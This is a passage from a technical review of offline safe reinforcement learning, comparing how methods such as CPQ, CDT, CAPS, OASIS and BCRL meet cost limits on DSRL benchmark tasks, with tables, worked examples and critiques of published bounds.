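BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag each add a Lagrange multiplier to a general offline method. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) is a sequence model that predicts the next action from recent history and the total reward and cost the user specifies. On four tasks (PointButton2, CarCircle1, CarCircle2 and BallRun), all seven methods have a mean cost above the limit.

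The method with the fewest failures is also the simplest. For each limit, it deletes every episode whose cost exceeds that limit and imitates the rest, with no cost critic or multiplier. But it earns less reward than CDT, with a normalized average of 0.34 in Safety-Gymnasium and 0.18 in MetaDrive, compared with 0.54 and 0.42 for CDT.

Keeping whole episodes seems important when filtering data for safety. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) tested two kinds of filtering on 15 DSRL tasks. Policies that imitated whole safe episodes met the cost limit on 12 tasks, while policies that imitated safe segments cut from episodes met it on only two. They argue that avoiding a hazard takes a whole sequence of actions, and that selecting smaller pieces breaks up this sequence. They also tried weighting individual transitions by their exact future cost instead of a learned estimate.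 The resulting costs still reached 235 on one robot and 169 on another, against a limit of 20, so even a perfect critic would not have kept this method within the limit on those robots.

The seven failures of safe-episode imitation occurred even though every episode in its training data was within the limit. Any excess must therefore come from differences between the imitator and the drivers it copied. For example, small steering errors can carry the car into positions that none of those drivers entered. On one hard driving task, the mean cost was 3.25 times the limit, while on the other eight driving tasks it was at most 0.4 times the limit.

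### Too reckless and too timid

CPQ can incur higher costs than any episode in the logged data. On CarButton2, where a car has to reach a button among hazards, its mean normalized cost (cost divided by the limit) is 12.51 across limits of 20, 40 and 80. The highest total cost of any logged episode for this task is 300. If every test episode had a total cost of 300, the mean would be only 8.75, so some of CPQ's episodes must have exceeded the highest cost in the log. Zheng and colleagues found the same on CarButton1 with a limit of 10, where CPQ averaged a cost of about 401 per episode and the highest logged cost is 250.

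These policies no longer behave like any logged driver over a whole episode. The total cost does not show whether the car entered states missing from the log or combined high-cost stretches that the log contains separately.

On all nine MetaDrive driving tasks, by contrast, CPQ's normalized cost is between 0.03 and 0.08, but its normalized reward is negative, which means its car earns less than the worst logged driver. BEAR-Lag also meets the limit on all nine, with rewards between −0.03 and 0.11. These are the only two learned methods that meet the limit on every driving task, and their cars hardly drive. Across the whole benchmark, CPQ counts as safe on 20 tasks, but its reward is below 0.1 on 14 of them.

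CDT, by contrast, exceeds the limit on 12 of the 16 navigation tasks and on none of the five speed-limit tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute its difficulty to randomness. The starting layout varies in the navigation tasks, and sometimes there is a clear path to the goal. The log therefore contains episodes with high reward and low cost that result more from the layout than from the driving, and a model that learns from episode totals cannot easily distinguish lucky layouts from careful driving. Haroon and Fleming tried requesting lower costs from CDT on eight navigation tasks, but it exceeded the limit at every requested cost, down to a fifth of the limit. It became safe when they retrained it on selected episodes that they had certified as mostly safe.

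Episode length may also matter. The circle tasks in Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym have almost identical definitions, but the Safety-Gymnasium versions generally run for more steps. The car's episodes last 500 steps in Safety-Gymnasium and 300 in Bullet-Safety-Gym. CPQ, CDT and safe-episode imitation all meet the limit on the shorter version but exceed it on the longer one, even though its limits are twice as high. Accumulating small errors could explain this, but the simulators also differ in other ways.

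### The same methods under stricter limits

Zheng and colleagues reran several of these methods on 26 of the 38 tasks, with a limit of 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere. The next table shows, for both papers, the number of failures on those 26 tasks and the average normalized cost on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks.

| Method | Unsafe of 26, Liu and colleagues | Unsafe of 26, Zheng and colleagues | Bullet average, looser limits | Bullet average, limit 5 | Ratio |
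|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the whole log | 22 | 26 | 3.36 | 10.58 | 3.1 |
| BCQ-Lag | 22 | 26 | 3.11 | 10.63 | 3.4 |
| COptiDICE | 20 | 24 | 2.55 | 7.64 | 3.0 |
| CPQ | 10 | 13 | 1.12 | 5.28 | 4.7 |
| CDT | 10 | 18 | 1.04 | 2.09 | 2.0 |

TREBI, a diffusion-based method not in the original benchmark, exceeded the limit on 21 of the 26 tasks.

Much of the increase in the averages is arithmetic. If a policy has the same raw cost $C$ whatever the limit, its scores are

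$$\frac{C}{3}\Big(\frac1{10}+\frac1{20}+\frac1{40}\Big)\approx0.058\,C\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{C}{5}=0.2\,C .$$

The second is 3.4 times the first. In Safety-Gymnasium every limit is twice as high in both papers, so the factor is also 3.4. A policy that always exactly met its limit would score 1 in both papers, giving a ratio of 1. The ratio therefore roughly indicates how much a method adjusts to its limit, from 1 if it adjusts fully to 3.4 if it doesn't adjust at all.

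Plain imitation provides a check because it ignores the limit. Its ratio should be 3.4 but is 3.1, which suggests how much two sets of runs can differ for other reasons. BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE have similar ratios. The smaller divisor explains nearly all of the increase in their scores, which means that a much stricter limit barely changed how these policies behaved. CDT did change its behaviour under the stricter limit, but not enough.

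CPQ's ratio of 4.7 means that its raw cost was probably higher under the stricter limit. Similarly, when Zheng and colleagues varied the limit in three environments, a smaller limit sometimes led to a higher final cost. CPQ's filter may explain its result, because a lower limit leaves more states in which every action scores zero, and in those states training does not favor lower-cost actions. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

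### When reruns disagree

In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) reran the methods on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with a limit of 5. Each mean covers three seeds and 20 episodes per seed, as in the earlier rerun.

| Method | Limits 10, 20 and 40, Liu and colleagues | Limit 5, Zheng and colleagues | Limit 5, Chemingui and colleagues |
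|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of safe episodes only | 2 of 8 | not tested | 7 of 8 |
| BEAR-Lag | 7 | not tested | 7 |
| COptiDICE | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| CDT | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| CPQ | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| FISOR | not tested | 0 | 2 |

Safe-episode imitation loses most of its advantage here. It exceeds the limit of 5 on seven tasks. On five of them the excess is moderate, with costs of roughly 6 to 8, but on BallRun and AntCircle the costs are above 22. A lower limit leaves fewer episodes to imitate and less room for error. A policy whose mistakes add 4 to the average cost might pass easily with a limit of 40 but fail with a limit of 5.

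The two columns for limit 5 should agree, but they differ for CPQ. Its normalized cost on CarRun is 10.49 in one paper and 0.20 in the other, and on CarCircle it is 4.48 and 0.00, respectively. Both papers use the same logs, limit and number of test episodes, so the difference presumably comes from the code, settings or seeds. FISOR met every limit in its own paper, but in the rerun its normalized cost is 1.28 on BallRun and 2.52 on DroneRun. Therefore, if one method meets the limit on two or three more tasks than another in a single paper, that is only weak evidence that it is safer.

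The choice of tasks can also change the results. The 26 tasks leave out every point-robot task and both Safety-Gymnasium circle tasks for the car. Chemingui and colleagues ran FISOR on the two point-robot circle tasks with a limit of 10, and its normalized costs were 14.93 and 18.02, or roughly 150 and 180 cost units per episode. These are by far the worst of the published FISOR results on unaltered DSRL logs described here.

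The rerun also includes CCAC, the constraint-conditioned method that Guo, Zhou and colleagues built to extend CPQ's penalty to states. It exceeded the limit on four of the eight tasks. On CarRun its average reward was 1.82, on a scale where 1 is the best recorded episode, and its average cost was about 123, compared with a maximum of 40 in the log. Both averages are far above the recorded maximums, so the policy was plainly behaving in ways that the log doesn't cover.

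Chemingui and colleagues' method, O3SRL, met the limit on all eight tasks. It restricts the Lagrange multiplier to a few fixed values, which in their main tests were five values from 0 to 5. For each chosen value $\lambda$, it replaces each logged reward $r$ with $r-\lambda\,(c-(1-\gamma)\kappa)$ and trains an ordinary offline method on the modified rewards for ten steps. It then picks the next value at random, with probabilities adjusted according to how earlier choices performed. This avoids estimating the policy's cost separately each time the multiplier changes. On seven further tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, with a limit of 10, it exceeded the limit once, with a cost 1.31 times the limit.

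### Thinner, more tempting and mislabelled logs

Liu and colleagues also altered the logs before training but left the tasks and test episodes unchanged. They report averages for each simulator, so the results show the direction of an effect but not how many tasks became unsafe.

Most methods had higher costs when the log contained fewer episodes. BCQ-Lag and CPQ were the most sensitive to this reduction, and CDT performed well with sparse data.

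The next alteration produces a log called "tempting". It deletes the episodes that fall in both the lower half of the cost range and the upper half of the reward range. This removes the drivers who were both fast and careful, so a program can no longer copy examples of high reward at low cost. The log still contains careful drivers who earned little and reckless drivers who earned a lot. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, the trained policies usually had higher rewards and higher costs.

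Deleting the high-reward episodes from the upper half of the cost range instead tended to make policies safer. This doesn't show that removing dangerous data always helps, because the log still contains high-cost episodes with lower rewards, and a critic can still learn from them where the dangers are. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* addresses logs with no unsafe samples, which give a critic no violations to learn from.

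The third alteration changes the records of 1%, 5% or 10% of the high-cost episodes to show a high reward and a cost below the limit. This imitates a log in which reckless driving occasionally looks safe, through luck or faulty recording. Several methods became much worse. For example, CPQ's reward in Safety-Gymnasium fell sharply while its cost rose.

A small share of false records can do a lot of damage when reckless episodes outnumber safe ones. Suppose the cost limit is 20, and a log has 200 safe episodes with an average cost of 8 and 800 reckless ones with an average cost of 60. A program keeps the episodes recorded as safe and imitates them.

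| Reckless episodes recorded as safe | Episodes kept | Share that is reckless | True average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 0% | 8 |
| 1% | 208 | 4% | 10 |
| 5% | 240 | 17% | 17 |
| 10% | 280 | 29% | 23 |

At 10%, even a perfect imitator would exceed the limit.

Haroon and Fleming propose a check for this kind of contamination. Their program ranks episodes with a safety score learned from comparisons between short clips. A person then judges whether each of 200 randomly chosen episodes exceeded the limit. Their experiments used the benchmark's cost function instead of a person. The program then picks a cut-off score that keeps the chance of certifying a selection with more than 25% unsafe episodes to at most 10%. If no cut-off qualifies, it issues no certificate. With the main settings, it certified a selection on only four of the 15 tasks.

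They stress that the certificate covers the training data, not the policy. A selection with 25% unsafe episodes can still have an average cost above the limit, and a policy that imitates the data can do worse than the data. The certificate also relies on correct judgments for the 200 episodes, so it would not reveal faulty recording if the judgments came from the same faulty records. Still, the policies they trained on these selections, whether or not the selections were certified, met the limit on 12 of 15 tasks, the same number as imitation with a correct label on every episode.

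### Reshaping a tempting log

Filtering can only select episodes already in the log. *OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) tested giving more weight to episodes with good combinations of reward and cost. This worked when the log covered the full range, but not with a tempting log, which lacked episodes that were both fast and careful. OASIS therefore generates new ones.

It trains a diffusion model on short stretches of the log, each labelled with its total reward and cost. To produce new data, it gives the model a logged state, a low target cost and a high target reward, and the model generates a sequence of states. A second network infers which action would lead from each state to the next, and two more predict the reward and cost of each step. It then trains BCQ-Lag, an ordinary offline method, on the generated data.

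Yao and colleagues tested this with tempting logs for six Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks and a limit of 20. BCQ-Lag exceeded the limit on all six tasks when trained on the original logs and on none when trained on the generated data, so the difference came from the data, not the learner. Among the other methods, plain imitation and BEAR-Lag exceeded the limit on six tasks, CDT on five, CPQ and COptiDICE on four, and FISOR on one. On BallCircle, generated data equal to less than 2% of the original log was enough to train a good policy.

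Although OASIS scored six out of six, at least one trained policy exceeded the cost limit on each of two tasks, CarCircle and DroneRun. Its mean cost over three seeds was 0.89 on CarCircle, with a standard deviation of 0.59, and 0.79 on DroneRun, with a standard deviation of 0.54. Three costs with either mean and standard deviation must include at least one above the limit of 1. The DroneRun policies also earned a normalized reward of only 0.13, compared with 0.62 for plain imitation.

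OASIS comes with a bound on how far a policy can exceed its limit, and the proof relies on an assumption that matters a great deal here. It starts from a correct inequality that includes the distance between the states the learned policy visits and the states the best policy visits. It then replaces the learned policy's states with those in the log, on the grounds that the learned policy's state distribution generally falls somewhere between the log's and the best policy's. With that step, the bound becomes

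$$|V_c^\pi-V_c^*|\;\le\;\frac{2C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big(D_{\mathrm{TV}}(d^{\mathcal D}\,\|\,d^*)+\mathbb{E}_{d^*}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\big]\Big).$$

$V_c^\pi$ and $V_c^*$ are the discounted costs of the learned policy and the best policy, $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a single step, and $d^{\mathcal D}$ and $d^*$ describe how often the log and the best policy visit each state. $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

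A simple case breaks this. Suppose the log comes from a perfect driver who never incurs a cost. The learned policy copies this driver except that at every step it has a 1% chance of a wrong turn into a ditch, where it stays at a cost of 1 per step. The log matches the best policy, so the first distance is 0, and the second is 0.01. With $\gamma=0.99$, the right-hand side is 2. The true discounted cost is

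$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}0.99^t\,(1-0.99^t)\approx50 .$$

Neither the log nor the best policy ever visits the ditch, so it does not lie between them. The assumption therefore rules out the drift into unlogged states that makes offline policies dangerous, and better training data does not make the assumption true. The experiments are the stronger evidence for OASIS, though Yao and colleagues acknowledge that reaching zero violations from imperfect logs remains difficult.

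### What the scores leave out

For these results, Liu and colleagues chose each method's settings by running trained policies in the simulator, which an operator with only a log could not do. They first tuned general settings with no cost limit, then searched for the best safety settings with the limit at 40, and finally tuned method-specific settings. They wanted to measure each method at its best, and they note that tuning without such trials is still an open research question. The failure counts are therefore probably too low for anyone who has to choose settings without trials. In Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive, 40 is the loosest of the three test limits, so the tuning may have favored it over the stricter ones.

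Whether a policy stays within its limit can depend on a single hyperparameter. When Chemingui and colleagues capped O3SRL's multiplier at 2 instead of 5, it exceeded the limit on five of the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks instead of none, and its cost on DroneCircle was 13.32 times the limit. On the same task, only the fourth of five candidate fixed multipliers gave a cost of zero with almost the same reward as O3SRL. The third gave a cost of 2.47 times the limit. Choosing a good fixed value would usually require trial runs, as Chemingui and colleagues point out, and so would choosing the cap.

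Averaging scores over the three limits hides violations of the lowest one. Plain imitation ignores the limit, so its raw cost can be calculated from its score. It counts as safe on seven of the 38 tasks, but on four of those (PointGoal1, PointPush1, PointPush2 and CarPush2) its raw cost is between 21 and 33, above the lowest limit of 20. Under the lowest limits alone, it would fail on 35 tasks instead of 31. This calculation is impossible for methods that train separately for each limit, because their published scores combine all three.

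Averages over tasks can also hide violations. *DexDICE* (2026) describes an imitation method that learns from ten high-reward episodes, ten safe ones and the whole log, with no reward or cost labels in training. On a revised version of the DSRL logs, the method's average cost is within the limit in all three simulators, but its cost exceeds the limit on seven of the 38 tasks.

CPQ fails on 47% of the tasks, but the proportion of its episodes that exceed the limit could be far higher or far lower, because a mean above the limit can come from every episode exceeding it or from a few with very large violations. The benchmark does not separate these cases.

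The published spreads do not supply the missing information. Liu and colleagues describe them as standard deviations over the 180 episodes, but that cannot be right for every entry. On one driving task, plain imitation has a normalized cost of 2.82 with a standard deviation of 0.00. Even if every episode had the same raw cost, dividing it by the limits of 10, 20 and 40 would give normalized costs of about 4.8, 2.4 and 1.2, so the standard deviation would be well above zero.

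All of these tests, including those with altered logs, run the policy in the environment that produced the original log. Liu and colleagues rank four things an evaluation should cover: safety, reward, generalization to unseen conditions, and resistance to misleading records. Their main results cover safety and reward, and the altered logs test the other two only by changing the training data. They leave metrics for environmental change and adversarial attacks (deliberate interference with the policy) to the future, so no DSRL score measures, for example, how a policy trained on a dry floor behaves on a wet one.

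## Asking a trained policy to meet a different cost limit

A changed cost limit is the easiest deployment change to test because the simulator stays the same. Researchers have published results from three kinds of test. In the first, they retrain the method for each new limit. In the second, they train one policy and give it limits between the lowest and highest total cost of any logged episode. In the third, which is the hardest, they give a trained policy a limit outside that range.

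### Retraining for a stricter limit

Xu and colleagues tested retraining in their original CPQ experiments. CPQ needs retraining when the limit changes because the limit sets both its pass-or-fail filter and the target cost for flagged actions. The test was mild because half of each log came from a safe policy.

Retraining soft-constraint methods for a stricter limit sometimes raised the final cost in Zheng and colleagues' tests. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar case in *GAS*. They trained CPQ and COptiDICE separately for limits of 10%, 20% and 30% of the highest cost in the log, and again for 70%, 80% and 90%. On DroneCircle, where the highest logged cost is 100, CPQ's normalized cost averaged 2.68 under the tight limits and 0.11 under the loose ones. Regardless of how the costs were split among the three limits in each group, these figures imply an average of at least 26 cost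 units per episode under the tight limits and at most 11 under the loose ones, so CPQ's cost was more than twice as high when it was trained for the tight limits. COptiDICE's averages of 1.24 and 0.27 correspond to about 20 and 21 units if its raw cost was the same at every limit within each group, so retraining seems to have changed very little.

One possible cause is that a stricter limit leaves fewer safe episodes to learn from. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on their own method by keeping the limit at 10 and discarding some of the safe episodes. On BallCircle, normalized cost was 0.59 with all of the safe episodes, 0.88 with a fifth and 2.50 with a twentieth. On DroneCircle, it rose from 0.34 to 0.78 to 2.37. The pattern was less regular on the driving tasks. On mediummean, the cost was 2.57 with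 a fifth of the safe episodes but 0.33 with a twentieth.

Errors in the cost critic can have the same effect. For example, a car may have three options at a gap between hazards, and the critic may badly underestimate the cost of one that does not appear in the logged data.

| Action | Predicted reward | Predicted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go round (logged) | 50 | 12 | 12 |
| Cut through (logged) | 80 | 30 | 30 |
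| Accelerate between the hazards (not logged) | 60 | 8 | 60 |

With a limit of 40, all three actions pass, and the car cuts through because that action has the highest predicted reward. The true cost is 30. With a limit of 10, only accelerating passes, and its true cost is 60. The stricter limit excludes the two actions whose costs the critic estimated accurately and keeps the one whose cost it underestimated. CPQ's penalty prevents this only for the unlogged actions that its detector identifies. Nobody seems to have measured how much each cause contributed to the higher costs in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

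### Giving the policy a target cost

An operator may want to change the cost limit from one day to the next, and retraining the policy each time takes time. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) avoids retraining by making the limit an input to the policy. The method, CDT, first labels every logged step with the total reward and total cost over the rest of the episode. It then trains a transformer, a network that processes sequences, to predict the logged action from the recent states, actions and labels.

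To use the policy, an operator supplies a target reward and a target cost in place of the labels. With targets of 80 and 10, the network produces actions like those logged drivers took when they had 80 reward and 10 cost still to come. If the first step brings a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, the program lowers the targets to 78 and 9 before the network produces the next action. The car therefore has to measure its own cost as it drives. Nothing in the procedure enforces the limit. The network imitates drivers whose remaining reward and cost matched the targets, and the operator hopes that the car's will too.

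Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out what this imitation amounts to. With unlimited data and perfect training, the policy for a target pair $F$ of reward and cost is

$$\pi_F(a\mid s)=\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(F\mid s,a)}{P(F\mid s)},$$

where $P(F\mid s)$ is the probability that the behaviour policy, starting from state $s$, ends up with exactly the pair $F$. Suppose half the drivers go round the hazards and half cut through, and that 20% of the first group and 5% of the second finish with a reward of 80 and a cost of 10. The overall share is 12.5%, so the policy goes round with probability $0.5\times0.20/0.125=0.8$.

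Suppose the operator asks for a reward of 80 and a cost of 5, a pair that no driver achieved. The formula becomes zero divided by zero. The network still produces an action, but the log does not determine which one. The request is an OOD input even if the state appears in the log and both numbers are common separately. For example, a remaining cost of 5 may appear often near the end of logged episodes, but never at the start with a reward of 80 still to come.

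Bai and colleagues also prove a bound on the mismatch between the target and the result. It is proportional to

$$\varepsilon\Big(\frac1{\alpha_F}+2\Big)H^2,$$

where $\alpha_F$ is the smallest probability, over starting states, that the behaviour policy achieves the target pair. $H$ is the episode length, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest probability that a step turns out differently from its usual outcome. The bound grows as the target becomes rarer in the log, and it has no finite value for a pair with no chance of occurring. It is also loose. For a 300-step episode and a pair that 1% of episodes achieve, taking the unknown constant as 1, $\varepsilon$ must be below about 0.0000001 to bring the mismatch under one cost unit.

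As printed, the inequality for cost is in the wrong direction. It limits how far the actual cost can fall below the target, so a policy with a target of 10 and an actual cost of 100 satisfies it. The same reasoning probably also limits how far the cost can exceed the target, because the formula's policy achieves the requested cost exactly in a deterministic environment, and rare departures from determinism can add only a limited amount.

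### Requests that ask for too much reward

An operator doesn't know which pairs of reward and cost are achievable, and may ask for too much reward at a given cost. CDT handles this by adding relabelled episodes to the log. It picks a random cost between the lowest and highest in the log, and a random reward above any that a logged episode achieved at that cost. It then finds the most rewarding episode within that cost and relabels a copy of it with the chosen reward and cost. For example, if CDT picks a reward of 90 and a cost of 10, and the best episode within that cost earned 70 at a cost of 8, the network trains on a copy of that episode with labels starting at 90 and 10. This teaches the network to stay within the cost limit and fall short of the requested reward when it can't meet both.

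Relabelling episodes cut CDT's average normalized cost from 1.54 to 0.72 in the original tests, which used five tasks and a cost limit of 10. With relabelling, the normalized cost was below 1 on every task. A standard decision transformer with only a target cost added as an input averaged 4.42. In a separate test with the target cost fixed, raising the target reward eventually pushed the version without relabelling over its limit, while the full version stayed within it.

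The relabelling covers reward targets that are too high but not cost targets that are too low, because the random costs never fall below the lowest cost of any logged episode. It also doesn't cover negative cost targets, because the logged cost labels are never negative and relabelling only raises them. If a car with a cost target of 5 has already incurred a cost of 7, its remaining target is −2, so the network receives an input unlike any in its training just after the car has broken its limit.

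Su and colleagues' method, Boundary-to-Region, uses relabelling more widely, but its main version needs retraining for each limit. It deletes every episode that exceeds the limit and raises the cost labels of the rest so that each starts at the limit. With a limit of 10, an episode that cost 4 gets labels that start at 10 and end at 6. The network therefore learns what to do with a target of 10 from all the safe episodes, whereas CDT learns this mainly from episodes that cost about 10. Averaged over the three standard DSRL limits, the method's cost was within the limit on 35 of 38 tasks, and the exceptions were CarCircle1, CarCircle2 and AntCircle, with normalized costs of 2.14, 1.90 and 1.36. When retrained for a limit of 5 on BallCircle, it had a normalized cost of 0.98.

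Su and colleagues also offer a safety theorem that does not follow from its assumptions. They assume that the planned cost is at most $\kappa-\delta/2$ and that prediction errors add up to less than $\delta$ over an episode. With a limit of 10, $\delta=4$ and total errors of 3, these assumptions allow a planned cost of 8 and a true cost of 11, but the theorem puts the expected cost at no more than 9. The proof bounds the cost by $\kappa+\delta/2$ and then treats this as a bound of $\kappa$.

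### Estimating the lowest cost still possible

Another approach is to estimate, at each step, how low the episode's total cost could still be. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) presents CAPS, a method that trains one policy to maximize reward, another to minimize cost and, optionally, several that mix the two aims in different proportions. CAPS also trains a reward critic and a cost critic. The cost critic predicts the total future cost if the car takes a given action and then drives so as to keep cost as low as possible.

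At each step, every policy outputs an action. CAPS adds each action's predicted cost to the cost already incurred, discards the actions whose total exceeds the limit, and takes the remaining one with the highest predicted reward. Suppose the limit is 20 and the car has already incurred a cost of 8. The reward policy outputs cutting through, with a predicted cost of 15, and the cost policy outputs going round, with a predicted cost of 6. The totals are 23 and 14, so the car goes round. If it had incurred only 2, both totals would be within the limit and it would cut through. If every total exceeds the limit, CAPS takes the action with the lowest predicted cost. A new limit changes only the comparison, so the networks don't need retraining.

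The rule lets the car use up its whole cost limit as long as a low-cost way to continue remains, which leaves little room for error in the cost critic. Chemingui and colleagues prove that with a perfect critic, the expected cost exceeds the limit, or the lowest achievable cost if that is higher, by at most $T\epsilon$. $T$ is the episode length, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference in the lowest remaining cost between two states that the same action could lead to. In a deterministic environment, $\epsilon$ is zero. In a 300-step episode with $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound allows an excess of 30.

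CAPS also can't be much safer than its lowest-cost policy. Its policies share most of one network, which improves reward but raises the cost of the policy trained to minimize cost. When Chemingui and colleagues ran that policy alone on CarGoal1, its cost was about 15 with one underlying offline method and about 20 with another. CAPS is therefore likely to exceed a cost limit of 10 on that task, even if the log contains lower-cost episodes.

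Budget-conditioned reachability, from Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, extends the idea behind FISOR from zero violations to a cost budget. Their method, BCRL, estimates the lowest expected future cost $V_C^*(s)$ from each state and the corresponding value $Q_C^*(s,a)$ for each action. An action is allowed if $Q_C^*(s,a)$ is within the current budget $\delta$. After each step the budget becomes

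$$\delta' = V_C^*(s')+\frac{\delta-Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

The fraction is the slack, the part of the budget that the lowest-cost continuation doesn't need. For example, suppose a car with a budget of 10 chooses a shortcut with an expected cost of 7, ignoring discounting. The slack is 3, which is added to the lowest cost of finishing to set the new budget. If that cost is 1 when the shortcut goes well and 13 when it goes badly, the new budget is 4 or 16. With equal chances, the average is still 10.

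The budget therefore rises after bad luck. CAPS does the opposite, because it counts the cost the car has incurred and so acts more cautiously after a high-cost stretch. BCRL's rule suits a soft constraint, and Brahmanage and Kumar prove that any policy that follows it keeps its expected cost within the limit. But individual episodes can still far exceed the limit. The proof also requires exact values of $V_C^*$ and $Q_C^*$, and a starting limit no lower than the lowest achievable expected cost.

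During training, BCRL pairs each logged transition with a random budget between $Q_C^*(s,a)$ and the highest possible discounted cost. The policy learns which actions go with which budgets. It doesn't check actions against the budget in use, so staying within that budget depends on how well it learned this relationship. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the highest budget is 100. For an action whose lowest future cost is 4, only about 1% of the random budgets would be 5 or less, so the policy gets little training on strict limits.

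GAS and RCDT, Bai and colleagues' method, add such estimates to policies that take a target pair. GAS trains two extra networks to predict the best reward that the logged data offer within the requested cost, and the cost that accompanies that reward. The policy receives these predictions along with the original request, so an unrealistic target reward does less harm. GAS also learns from segments of episodes, so it can switch from one episode to a good continuation from another.

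RCDT gives more weight to logged episodes with high reward and low cost, and adds a reward critic and a cost penalty to CDT's training. The penalty's weight rises when the policy's estimated cost exceeds a reference level. That level is fixed during training and isn't the limit the operator later requests, so the penalty makes the policy more careful in general. The penalty also relies on a cost critic, which CDT avoids. This critic is trained on actions the new policy chooses and may underestimate their costs. The Q-learning Penalized Transformer, also from 2026, likewise combines a transformer with learned value estimates.

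### One policy at several limits within the logged range

Chemingui and colleagues tested trained policies under a series of cost limits on all 38 DSRL tasks. The table shows how many tasks each policy passed. The two versions of CAPS use different offline learning methods, IQL and SAC+BC.

| Limit in Safety-Gymnasium / elsewhere | CAPS (IQL) | CAPS (SAC+BC) | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 5 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
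| 20 / 10 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 40 / 20 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 80 / 40 | 33 | 35 | 25 |

Every policy passes fewer tasks as the cost limit tightens, and at the strictest setting even the better version of CAPS fails more than half of them. The main result for that version, 34 of 38 tasks passed, is based on normalized cost averaged over the other three settings. At the strictest of those three, it passes only 28 tasks, so at least six of the 34 fail at that setting.

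The original CDT paper reported that actual cost closely followed the target and stayed under it across the logged range. CDT did worse in GAS's experiments, which covered 12 tasks and limits from 10% to 90% of the highest logged cost. Averaged over the three tight limits, CDT exceeded the limit on eight tasks, CAPS on four and GAS on none. CDT's highest average normalized costs, about 2.25, were on the two Safety-Gymnasium circle tasks for the car. At the loose limits, CDT was too cautious. On the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, its normalized cost averaged 0.76 and its reward 0.80, while GAS came closer to the limit (0.87) and got a higher reward (0.86). CDT evidently adjusts its cost in the requested direction, but not far enough at either tight or loose limits.

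Three caveats apply to GAS's perfect count. Its average on PointCircle2 is 0.99 over three limits and five training runs, so some of those runs almost certainly exceeded their limits. The "tight" limit, ten per cent of the highest logged cost, varies by task. It is 4 on CarRun but 40 on CarCircle2, which is twice the strictest limit DSRL uses there. Liu and colleagues also chose a target reward by hand for each task and limit, although they found that GAS stayed safe over a wide range of target rewards.

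If CDT exceeds tight cost limits, an operator could set a target below the real limit. Su and colleagues tried targets of 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of the limit on four tasks, though they describe the results as coming from separately trained versions of CDT. On CarCircle, lowering the target to 70% cut the normalized cost from 0.90 to 0.61, almost in proportion. On mediummean, lowering the target made no useful difference, and the cost stayed between 1.85 and 1.97. Lower targets also failed to make CDT safe in Haroon and Fleming's tests.

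Su and colleagues also trained a single Boundary-to-Region policy for limits of 10, 20 and 40 together. On BallCircle its raw costs were about 9, 15 and 16, so it stayed within all three limits, but its cost barely rose when the limit went from 20 to 40. On easysparse it exceeded the limit of 20, with a normalized cost of 1.12, as did the policy trained for that limit alone (1.08). At the limit of 10, the shared policy had a higher cost than the policy trained only for that limit on all three tasks tested. The shared policy was tested only at limits it was trained on, so the results don't show how it would handle other limits, such as 15.

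Brahmanage and Kumar report BCRL's results as averages over three cost limits. BCRL's mean cost was within the limit on all 28 tasks in their main results, while CAPS exceeded it on three and CDT on 12. Several of BCRL's averages are close to the normalized limit of 1, including 0.99 on SwimmerVelocity and 0.98 on CarRun, so BCRL probably exceeded the strictest limit on some tasks. Bai and colleagues also tested each RCDT policy at several limits on DSRL and report better trade-offs between reward and cost than earlier methods.

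BCRL's other test uses records of real ships in the Singapore Strait. It is useful evidence about learning from a real log, but not about changing the limit. BCRL's policy completed 88% of the voyages, compared with 73% for CAPS. It came too close to other ships at a rate of 0.26, compared with 0.23 for CAPS and 0.30 for the recorded ships. CCAC had the lowest rate, 0.11, but never completed a voyage.

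### A limit of 5 when the cheapest logged episode cost 12

Liu and colleagues tested CDT outside the logged range only with targets above the highest logged cost. The policy's cost levelled off instead of rising with the target, and it maintained its reward. A simpler imitator that also took the limit as an input did worse, with its cost rising sharply on CarRun and its reward falling on the other tasks. CDT's result is encouraging, but a policy can meet a looser limit without changing its behaviour, while a limit below every logged cost requires behaviour that no complete episode in the log demonstrates.

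Suppose a log records two drivers who pass through the same midpoint. The first has a cost of 2 before the midpoint and 10 after it, and the second has 10 before and 2 after, so each episode has a total cost of 12. A car that starts like the first driver and finishes like the second has a cost of 4, so it can meet a limit of 5 although neither driver did. In a different log, both drivers have a cost of 6 in each half, so every combination has a total cost of 12. The table shows how each method handles both logs, assuming accurate critics.

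| Method | Halves that combine to a cost of 4 | No combination below 12 |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | The request is OOD at the start. If the car happens to start cheaply, its remaining target of 3 may lead it to the cheap finish. | The request is OOD, and the log offers no way to meet it. |
| Boundary-to-Region | It deletes both episodes and has nothing to train on. | The same. |
| CAPS | The cheap start passes the filter, and the car can finish at a cost of 4. | Every action fails the filter. The car takes the cheapest and ends at 12. |
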